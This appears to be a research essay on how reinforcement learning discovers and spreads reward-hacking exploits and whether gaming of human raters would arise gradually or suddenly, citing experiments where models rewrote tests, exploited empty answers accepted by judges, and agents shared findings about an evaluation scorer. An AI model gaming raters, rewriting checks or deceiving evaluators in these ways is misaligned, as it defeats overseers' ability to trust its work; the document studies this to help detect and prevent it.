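One success is rarely enough, because each training step changes the policy only slightly. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a model needs to learn a behavior. They trained very small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. By choosing the games, they controlled how often the models would switch to the hammer. They then had the models attempt each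 puzzle several times, rewarded them for solving it, and calculated in advance how many of these groups of attempts should contain a winning switch. When they expected about 10 such groups over a run, the model learned to switch in 10% of runs. This rose to 50% with 35 expected groups and 90% with 80.

The rare action in these games was the right one, but reinforcement learning would work the same way for a rewarded exploit. The last column of the table applies the figure of 35 to exploits.

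| Chance of trying the exploit on each attempt | Expected tries in a million attempts | Chance of at least one try | Attempts needed for even odds of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 35,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | About 10% | 350 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | About 1% | 3.5 billion |

The last column is a rough guide. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training method, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The column assumes that every try succeeds and falls in a different group. It also assumes that the chance of trying the exploit stays constant until the model learns it. When switching was too rare for the models to learn, training kept rewarding the key and so made switching rarer still. Similarly, rewards for honest work could make an undiscovered exploit even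 less likely.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how models find the empty answers that some AI judges accept, such as a lone curly bracket or just the words "Thought process:". A small model rarely found these answers by itself. In one run it produced 5 of them in 76,800 attempts, and they never became common. So the researchers added 14 kinds of empty answer to the model's training examples before starting reinforcement learning.

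An exploit then caught on in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to catch on had the highest product of two rates measured before reinforcement learning: how often the model tried it and how often the judge accepted it. The acceptance rate alone predicted which exploit would catch on first in only 6 runs. The model had usually been rewarded for an exploit several hundred times before it caught on.

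If human raters are similar, a model will first learn to exploit a blind spot that its ordinary answers already hit fairly often, such as a liking for agreement, rather than the raters' worst one. Training could still fail to discover a subtle deception that would earn more reward each time it succeeded.

### Exploits that pay off by degrees

The arithmetic underestimates how easily training can discover exploits that earn partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5 percent of the time learned to produce it almost always. One that started at 0.5 percent reached only 10 percent, and one that had not produced it in 10,000 samples never learned it. But when the researchers gave partial credit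 for similar text, the model that had started at 0.5 percent reached nearly 50 percent.

Raters reward even small amounts of many faults. If a slightly more confident answer scores slightly better, training can lead a model step by step to a level of confidence it would never have shown at first. Deception often can't be learned this gradually, because clumsy attempts that the rater catches score worse than honesty, as in Steinhardt's example. Trial and error should therefore find exaggerations much more easily than elaborate lies.

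Training is also more likely to discover an exploit that tends to accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to an AI judge's scores for features such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It generally started later where the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. On one set of tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them.

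### When a model can think of the exploit

Trial and error is especially bad at finding exploits with several steps. If an exploit takes four unusual steps, and a model takes each one by chance once in 100 times, it completes all four once in 100 million attempts. A more capable model might know how its evaluator works, think of the whole plan once in 1,000 attempts, and carry it out reliably. Over a million attempts, the first model would have about a 1 percent chance of completing the exploit even once, while the second would complete it about 1,000 times.

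The need for exploration is a reason to expect gradual failure at first and possibly sudden failure later. Models that find exploits by chance will mostly learn common, mild ones, which gives developers time to respond. A model that can use its knowledge of an evaluator to work out exploits nobody has tried might find many rare ones at around the same time, because the same kind of reasoning leads to all of them.

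The change could look sudden even if this ability grew steadily. A developer might train each new model on a million attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' figures imply that if the chance of trying an exploit rose a thousandfold, from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, nine in ten training runs would still fail to learn it. A further eightfold rise would be enough for nine in ten to learn it.

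A model might also think of an exploit and decide not to use it. The chance that it tries the exploit is the chance that it thinks of it multiplied by the chance that it then acts on the idea, and honest habits lower the second number. But those habits would have to be very reliable, because a model that thought of an exploit on every attempt and resisted it 999 times in 1,000 would still try it about a thousand times in a million attempts.

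*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much prior knowledge can help. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that checked the answer. The researchers first collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an honest answer, for instance by rewriting the check. About 1.2 percent of its solutions that passed the check were cheats. Reinforcement learning can easily discover an exploit this common.

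When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight smaller models by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took the models that had not cheated, trained them on about 15,600 of o4-mini's solutions, fewer than 200 of which were cheats, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Several now learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two of them cheated in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at their peak. The examples also affected how models cheated. One model that had found an exploit without the examples changed the target to a number it could reach, while one that had seen them rewrote the check.

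These smaller models got their knowledge from examples and did not have to work anything out about their evaluator. In other experiments, researchers tell the model about the exploits. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in production training environments and, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), hinted at the exploits in the model's instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* does the same with 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. Such experiments can show what happens once a model knows about an exploit, but not how long it would have taken to find one unaided.

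In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models small games drawn as text, with no training on the task, no hints and no explanation of the goal. In a boat race where certain tiles gave points, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile instead of completing laps. Confusion about the goal may explain some of this behavior, since another model that scored badly did much better when told to complete laps. In another game, the models took a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. The models found ways to score without practice, but apparently not by reasoning about who was watching.

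Evidence that earlier systems could reason about an evaluator was also weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and found that, on balance, the evidence pointed weakly against situational awareness. They warn that this finding depends heavily on how the studies are scored and does not rule out situational awareness in later models.

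### Discoveries that spread

A model doesn't have to discover an exploit separately on every task. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested their puzzle models on nine kinds of obstacle. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of them, in 53 for all nine, and in 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of using the tool there rose by 93 percentage points. If exploits generalize like this, a model might learn one where it is easy to find and use it on tasks where it would never have found it by trial and error.

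A model that learns mild gaming might also move on to more serious exploits. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on mild gaming would go on to alter their own reward, and found that they did, at very low rates. Uuk and colleagues report that this kind of generalization persisted despite standard countermeasures. They still call the evidence on reward hacking only "weakly plausible," a judgment of its quality rather than an estimate of probability, because the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that the behavior arises under natural conditions. But a low rate in a test is less reassuring if training continues and rewards the behavior. A user would rarely see an exploit that a model tries once in 1,000 attempts, but over a million training attempts it would occur about 1,000 times, giving reinforcement learning many chances to strengthen it.

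Discoveries can spread between agents without further training. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents meant to work in isolation had shared findings with one another. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. When agents share findings, each agent's chance of discovering a flaw matters much less. If 1,000 agents searched independently and each had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and it could tell the others.

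This incident is better evidence than the text games are that capable models will investigate how they are evaluated. But the scorer was automated and the incident happened during an evaluation, so it does not show that training on human approval would produce the same behavior.

### Noticing and patching

Exploits that models find by chance often look strange, and people would reject many that fool an AI judge, such as a lone curly bracket given as the solution to an equation. An exploit that raters never approve earns no reward, however often the model tries it. One of the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments almost never accepted an empty answer, and no model learned to exploit it. Strange outputs also show developers what to fix. Neither protection works well against an exploit that looks like good work, the kind a model that understood its raters well would choose.

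Patches can fail if the model has other exploits available. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had caught on first in an earlier run from the same starting point. Another exploit caught on instead, only 10 training steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other. But the researchers had planted 14 kinds of exploit, so replacements were easy to find. A model that had found its only exploit through long trial and error would probably need another long search, while one that could reason about its evaluator might find a replacement almost immediately.

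Developers may also struggle to close loopholes fast enough. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2026 report that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. They also point to the Hugging Face incident as a reason to doubt that developers can close every loophole in advance.

Their own approach is to delay gaming. They trained models on programming problems with a known loophole and recorded when at least half of the attempts exploited it. Models that gamed more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. Allowing more attempts per problem or starting with easier problems could make it happen earlier. They used a simulation to choose better orderings of the same problems, which nearly doubled the average training time before gaming became dominant. But the loophole remained, and the method depends on recognizing gaming when it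 happens.

### Measuring discovery

A direct test would train increasingly capable models on the same tasks, with the same flawed evaluator and the same number of attempts. The evaluator would have some flaws that ordinary answers sometimes exploit by chance, and others that are almost impossible to exploit without understanding how the evaluator works. Half of the models at each level of ability would receive an accurate description of the evaluator, but no list of its flaws.

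If the description helped slightly more with each increase in ability, that would support the reply that the change is gradual. If it made no difference up to some level of ability and then led models to many of the hidden flaws, the threshold argument would be much stronger. The experiments so far cannot distinguish these outcomes. Lyu and colleagues trained one model, Deng and colleagues used two sizes from one family, and neither team used human raters.

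Researchers would also need to record how often each model tried each exploit before training, since a large increase in that rate could go unnoticed until the exploit became common. Sampling is a slow way to measure a rate of one in 100,000. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided most of the sampling by calculating the probability of the rare action directly from the model, which works only when researchers already know which action to look for.

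## What would make the change sudden

Once a model has found a way to game the raters during training, how often it does so depends on how many inputs give a higher reward for gaming than for honesty. Developers will see gaming increase gradually if the higher reward shifts to gaming on one input after another, and suddenly if it shifts on many inputs at once.

### Replacing the task or making exceptions

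Suppose again that raters approve or reject each answer and make predictable errors on a share e of inputs. A model that makes a wholesale switch predicts, on every input, which answer the rater will approve and gives that answer, so its approval rate equals its prediction accuracy. An honest model that can do the tasks wins approval on 1 − e of inputs. The switch therefore increases approval only if the model predicts verdicts with accuracy above 1 − e, which is 95 percent when e is 5 percent.

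This condition is demanding because a model also loses approval when it misjudges the rater on ordinary cases. A model that spotted every rater error but misjudged the rater on another 6 percent of inputs would win approval 94 percent of the time, less often than an honest model. Better raters make the condition stricter: if e falls to 1 percent, the model must predict the rater with more than 99 percent accuracy.

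A model that games selectively risks much less, because it can ignore the rater except where it expects the rater to make an error. Its approval rate starts to rise with the first error it spots with better than even confidence, and rises a little more with each further error. The gain is therefore gradual, whereas a wholesale switch raises approval only once the model predicts the rater well enough.

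With the same knowledge of the rater, a selective model can always do at least as well as one that has switched completely, since it can ignore any predicted error that is probably not there. Reward alone therefore doesn't favor a complete switch. Simplicity might, because one rule for every input is simpler than a rule with exceptions. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because on most inputs the approved answer is the right one, and the model usually has to do the task to find it. A model that had switched completely would still do good work most of the time, as Cotra's Alex does in the laboratory.

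### Penalties delay the change and sharpen it

Raters who catch a deception may punish it more than an ordinary mistake. Let c be this extra cost, measured in lost approvals. A successful attempt then gains one approval and a failed one loses 1 + c. If a share q of attempts succeed, gaming pays when q is greater than (1 − q)(1 + c), which is the same as

q > (1 + c)/(2 + c)

q has to exceed 0.5 without a penalty, and 0.9 if c is 8. In the earlier example of ratings from 1 to 7, where deception had to succeed 91 percent of the time, c is 9.

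The table shows increasingly capable models, with e at 5 percent. Each model games the evaluation wherever it predicts an error, if doing so raises its reward, and otherwise responds honestly. Gains are in percentage points of approval, net of any penalties.

| Share of errors spotted (r) | Share of guesses that are right (q) | Inputs gamed, no penalty | Gain, no penalty | Inputs gamed, c = 8 | Gain, c = 8 |
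|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.9% | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.3% | 2.7 | 0 or 3.3% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 3.8% | 3.2 | 3.8% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 4.6% | 4.4 | 4.6% | 3.2 |

Without a penalty, gaming grows in small steps. With a penalty, the first three models are honest, and the fourth gets the same reward whether it games 3.3 percent of its inputs or none. A model that always chose the behavior with the highest reward would jump from gaming none of its inputs to gaming about 3.3 percent of them as q passed 0.9. Its reward would change smoothly, so a developer who watched only the average reward would miss the jump.

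The jump is so large because the penalty suppressed gaming while the models kept learning about their raters. The penalty also makes the warning harder to interpret. In the first row without a penalty, raters catch two attempts for every three that succeed. When gaming begins under the penalty, they catch one for every nine that succeed. In both cases they catch attempts on about 0.3 percent of inputs, so a developer who counted only caught attempts would think the two problems equally serious.

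Punishing deception is still useful because the penalty keeps less capable models honest and reduces the reward that more capable models get from gaming. A developer could also train a test copy of each model without the penalty to see how much gaming the penalty was preventing.

In real training, the change would be more gradual. At q = 0.91, an attempt gains a tenth of an approval on average, but each attempt either gains 1 or loses 9. It would take roughly 800 attempts to distinguish the average gain from chance, compared with about 20 at q = 0.95.

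A KL penalty smooths the change further. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model games one in 1,000 of the inputs where it expects an error. Under the formula Lambert derives, the best policy would still game one in 1,000 of them when q was 0.9, but about 13 percent when q was 0.95 and about half when q was 0.97. With β at 0.5, the share would stay below 1 percent even if every attempt succeeded.

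### One error at a time, or all at once

The table uses a single confidence level for all the errors a given model spots, but in practice the model's chances of success would vary from question to question. Gaming would then become worthwhile gradually rather than all at once. Suppose c is still 8 and the model's chances, on the inputs where it expects an error, are spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points. Gaming is worthwhile on none of these inputs when the middle of the range is at 0.8, on a quarter of them at 0.85, and on half at 0.9.

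The change becomes sudden again if a single discovery raises the model's chances of success on every input. Suppose those chances range from 0.7 to 0.9, which is too low for gaming to be worthwhile. The model then learns that raters never open the logs attached to its answers, and this cuts its chance of failure on each input by two-thirds. Its chances of success now range from 0.9 to about 0.97, and gaming is worthwhile on nearly all of these inputs.

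A smaller penalty can have the same effect even if the model learns nothing new about raters' errors. If c falls from 8 to 1, gaming is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above two-thirds, which includes every chance in the original range. This might happen when a model moves from closely checked training to work where a failed attempt is penalized only lightly.

A change that training makes on one task can also spread to others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict gaming. For each programming problem, it tracks the chances of an honest solution, a cheat or some other result, and what happens on one problem can change the chances on others. Developers can weaken such links by varying who rates, what raters see and how long they have, so that no single fact about the raters holds for every input.

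### Redirecting a planner

The discovery might also be a new use for knowledge the model already has. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how this could happen in a network that plans, meaning it searches possible actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training selects networks by a separate objective, which in RLHF is approval. Training may make approval part of the planner's objective, which they call internalization. Alternatively, in what they call modeling, the network may learn about approval as a fact about the world while its planner pursues something else.

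A network of the second kind already has both a planner and a model of its rater, and needs only a connection between them to play the training game. Training could build each part slowly for other reasons, since planning helps with long tasks and knowledge of readers helps with predicting text. Once the two were connected, the planner could use the model of the rater on every kind of task. Of the mechanisms considered here, this is the most direct route to a wholesale switch, because a small internal change would alter what guides the network's behavior everywhere.

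Hubinger and colleagues give a reason why such a connection might come late. Training adjusts each part of a network based on what the other parts already do, so a part that depends on several others brings no benefit until those work. But they also point out that each small piece of information about the training objective can raise the score by itself, so training can add these pieces step by step. A model that learned this way would start using its knowledge of raters gradually, with no single moment of connection.

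They also describe a sudden change that needs no new connection. An agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid, while training rewards corner A. It will run five times, and its trainers can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it heads for B immediately, they retrain it to go to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Its behavior then reverses after the second run, although its aim and knowledge stay the same. This agent cares about later runs and knows when training ends, which is more than the threshold argument requires.

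Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments but no trained example. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, provide evidence from language models for examining part of that account. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests, but did not suggest it. For roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, mostly without success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with commands that just printed a message, and this soon became their main approach. The same sequence appeared in five repetitions with each model.

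Wu and Tang also examined the models' internal representations of shortcuts, deception and being evaluated. They located these representations using pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. Reinforcement learning left all three almost unchanged, but the one for shortcuts became more active as gaming increased. Training had apparently put an existing concept to a new use, which is what redirection would look like. However, the representation of being evaluated tracked gaming only weakly, and they did not identify a planner. Wu and Tang think the models were taking shortcuts more than reasoning about their evaluator.

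The return to gaming depended on how much reward the models earned from honest work. Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each training step, and gaming took over sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests, although the other model did. Giving models tasks they can do is therefore one way to prevent this particular jump.

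*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found something similar within single attempts. The researchers used everyday stories to extract an internal signal that a task is going badly. The signal rose over the turns before a model cheated on difficult or impossible programming tasks. Weakening it moderately made Qwen cheat less, but weakening it further made Qwen read failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS, the signal did not distinguish cheating from honest failure. These models gamed selectively, but the gaming followed a sign that they themselves were failing, whereas the selective gaming in the table depends on the model expecting the evaluator to fail.

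Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting what a model can learn about its training objective, but doubt that developers can do this for systems deployed where such information is easy to find. Wu and Tang instead reduced the reward for attempts in which the shortcut representation was unusually active. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that parameter updates changed direction much more in runs with gaming than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions typical of clean runs delayed gaming on mathematical problems. However, gaming that is delayed may still arrive suddenly, and if a model keeps learning about its evaluators in the meantime, a method that only postpones gaming could have the same drawback as a penalty.

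### Competition between circuits

Behavior can also jump when two ways of fitting the same data compete inside a network. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network learns its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones, and much later begins to get the new ones right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits, or internal mechanisms for computing an answer, one that memorizes the examples and one that applies a general rule. The network learns to memorize first, but the general circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. The paper's training setup includes weight decay, which favors small parameters, so once the general circuit begins to form, it gradually replaces the memorizing one.

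In a simple simulation built to test the explanation, there was no delay when the network learned both circuits equally fast. When the general circuit was the less efficient one, it never took over. The simulation made a circuit slow to learn by defining its strength as the product of two numbers, each of which grows in proportion to the other. The general circuit started near zero and did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500. A connection between a planner and a model of the rater might develop in the same way if each half were useless without the other.

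Memorizing takes more of a network's capacity with every example added, while a general rule takes the same amount however many examples it covers. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Something similar could happen with rater errors. Suppose that memorizing one kind of error takes 1 unit of capacity and a general model of the rater takes 40. Memorizing takes less capacity if there are 30 kinds of error, but the general model takes less if there are 50, and it also predicts errors that never came up in training. A network that switched to the general model would exploit familiar errors about as much as before, but it could suddenly start exploiting unfamiliar ones.

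The change can also be partial. Near the critical amount of data, Varma and colleagues produced a network that settled at 83 percent accuracy on new examples. They also found that a network that had learned the general rule lost it after further training on a much smaller dataset. If the analogy holds, a developer who eliminated whole kinds of rater error could keep a model from learning a general theory of its raters, or make it lose one it had already learned. Changing the strength of weight decay should not help, because under this explanation it does not move the balance point.

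That extrapolates a long way from results in small networks, and the evidence from language models is less direct. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that models with 35 to 130 million parameters handled some grammatical patterns first in phrases they had seen and only later in phrases they had not. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that become able to learn from examples in a prompt and then lose this ability as circuits compete for capacity. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding that, in large-scale pretraining, models begin to generalize at different times in different subjects. Many small jumps at different times would add up to a fairly smooth increase in gaming, unless most of the gaming relied on the same circuit.

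Reinforcement learning can also produce long plateaus and sudden jumps for the simpler reason that early successes are too rare to reinforce often. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts. They first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then quickly rose to nearly 100 percent. Sun and colleagues also call this grokking, but they attribute the plateau to the scarcity of successes.

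*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a very simple language-model design. When each difficulty level is only slightly above the last, success at one level makes the next learnable, and progress is smooth. Large gaps between levels produce plateaus and then jumps. The paper's experiments on multiplying longer and longer numbers followed the same pattern. The easier problems also have to be of the right kind. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the hard ones, while equally difficult puzzles about numbers did not.

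These experiments were about solving problems, but gaming may follow the same rule. Ordinary raters make errors that range from obvious to subtle, so a model can start by exploiting the easy ones and move to slightly harder ones, and its gaming should grow gradually. A developer who corrects all the errors that are easy to find removes those early steps, which reduces gaming and may prevent it altogether. But if a model does learn to exploit the remaining errors, it is more likely to do so abruptly. Leaving easy errors in place would make the change smoother, but only because the model would learn to game sooner.

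### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some jumps appear only because of how researchers measure performance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and said that extending the trend from smaller models could not have predicted it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these abilities looked sudden because of the chosen measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model's underlying score may rise smoothly with size while the benchmark reports only how often that score exceeds a pass mark, which can make the improvement look sudden.

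A deception might consist of ten statements, any one of which could give it away. If each statement has an 80 percent chance of getting past the rater, the whole deception succeeds 11 percent of the time. Its success rate rises to 35 percent if each statement has a 90 percent chance, and to 90 percent if each has a 99 percent chance. A study that recorded only whether the rater was fooled would show a steep rise, even if the skill behind it had improved steadily. Averages can also mislead, because if gaming falls on easy inputs while it rises on hard ones, the total may stay flat for several generations of models and then climb.

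Better measurement does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large collections of exam questions using the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers from different random starting settings, and the results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), such clusters can coexist with gradual change across many runs. The chance that a run acquires an ability may rise smoothly with model size, even though each run either acquires it or doesn't.

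With human feedback, approve-or-reject scoring can also cause a real jump in gaming, because training rewards only the answers that pass. Finer ratings would give partial credit, so gaming would probably develop earlier and more gradually.

Developers who want to see a change coming can measure how likely a model is to try each exploit, and they can also repeat small training runs instead of relying on one. Repeating runs looks harder in Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* than she expects it to be, because in her story Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run. She says she chose this for simplicity and thinks developers are more likely to keep training and improving large models over many years.

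An abrupt change can also be predictable. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same training recipe reached a 50 percent cheating rate at quite different times. Yet their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the typical time for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11 percent. Estimates from five actual runs of the larger model were off by 24 percent. Such predictions still depend on recognizing cheats, which is often harder when they exploit the errors of human raters.

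## What over-optimization experiments show about sudden and gradual failure

In an over-optimization experiment, researchers adjust a model's outputs to raise an imperfect score and measure their quality by a second standard not used in training. Both sides of the dispute about a threshold can cite such experiments. In some, quality rises and then declines smoothly, which would give developers time to stop, while in others it drops sharply once models reach a certain size.

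### Curves that rise and then fall

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured an early over-optimization curve in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used RLHF to train a series of language models to summarize Reddit posts, all against the same reward model but with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Raters then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At first, the summaries improved as the penalty weakened. As it weakened further, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but raters liked the summaries less and less.

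The policies had found errors in the reward model's predictions of what raters prefer. One likely error concerns length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the better version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for human judges. The raters noticed the decline, so this experiment shows a policy exploiting the reward model's errors and gives little evidence about the raters' own errors.

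Human judgments cost too much for researchers to measure such curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies for the gold model. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

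They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization works against it. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the best-of-n gain is d − 0.1d², which peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The KL divergence of best-of-n, which equals d², is log n − (n − 1)/n. Reaching d = 5 would therefore mean choosing among about 200 billion responses, more than anyone would sample in practice. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results only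 up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to zero at about d = 7.4. The formula implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues think it probably fails.

Simple random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an output with proxy score s is then

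s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy score reflects a rise in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer indicates quality. The value of b fell smoothly as proxy size increased.

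Collecting new labels during training should postpone the decline. If developers divide a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the second formula implies an extra gain of b·d·log k. In the example with b at 0.5, a policy at d = 7.4 would gain nothing with one stage but about 5.1 with four. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that a and b stay the same across stages.

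Their result on policy size matters most for the threshold argument. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy much sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and improved less.

This only weakly supports the reply that gaming grows gradually, because a threshold could lie above both model sizes tested. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the trends may not hold once models can.

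### Newer curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose in line with the square root of log M, which increases by only 40 percent over that 500-fold range. Their theory implies that the amount of optimization a developer can safely apply, measured by KL divergence, also grows only with log M.

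The same pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. This would be expected because random errors average out, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold with systematic errors. Both the theory and the experiment assume that people's choices reflect true quality plus chance. Aouad and colleagues selected among or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies, so no model in their experiment could learn a new way to exploit the proxy.

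In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. The evaluators were language models that compared two stories. Some wrote out their reasoning first (reasoning judges), and others answered directly (direct judges). The gold standard was a larger model trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the direct judges produced policies with higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons.

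In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, but had fallen to 501 by step 460. Another policy, trained with the same kind of judge but one that had not been taught to agree with the gold standard, was at 542 by then. Teaching the judge to agree with the gold standard had raised the peak but had not prevented the later decline. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, an evaluator's error rate on ordinary outputs is evidently a poor guide to how reliable it remains when a policy trains against it.

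### Sharp drops in larger networks

Gao's formulas describe what happens as one policy moves away from its starting point. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared different policies, which is closer to the subject of the threshold argument. They trained networks in four simulated environments using nine flawed rewards, and increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

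| Environment | Flaw in the reward | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Did not fall |
| Highway traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Fell sharply |
| Highway traffic | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Fell sharply |
| Highway traffic | Measures speed only near the merging point | Fell sharply |
| COVID policy | Gives health too little weight | Did not fall |
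| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Fell sharply |
| Riverraid, a video game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Did not fall |
| Riverraid, a video game | Penalizes shooting | Did not fall |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of cost | Fell without a sharp change |

The speed reward gives the clearest example. The network controlled cars that had to join a highway already carrying simulated human drivers. Smaller networks merged their cars, slowing the others slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous drivers on the highway then no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the stopped cars never arrived.

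Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of ability. More training in Riverraid first raised and then lowered the true reward. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward but left the flawed reward about the same. More accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly.

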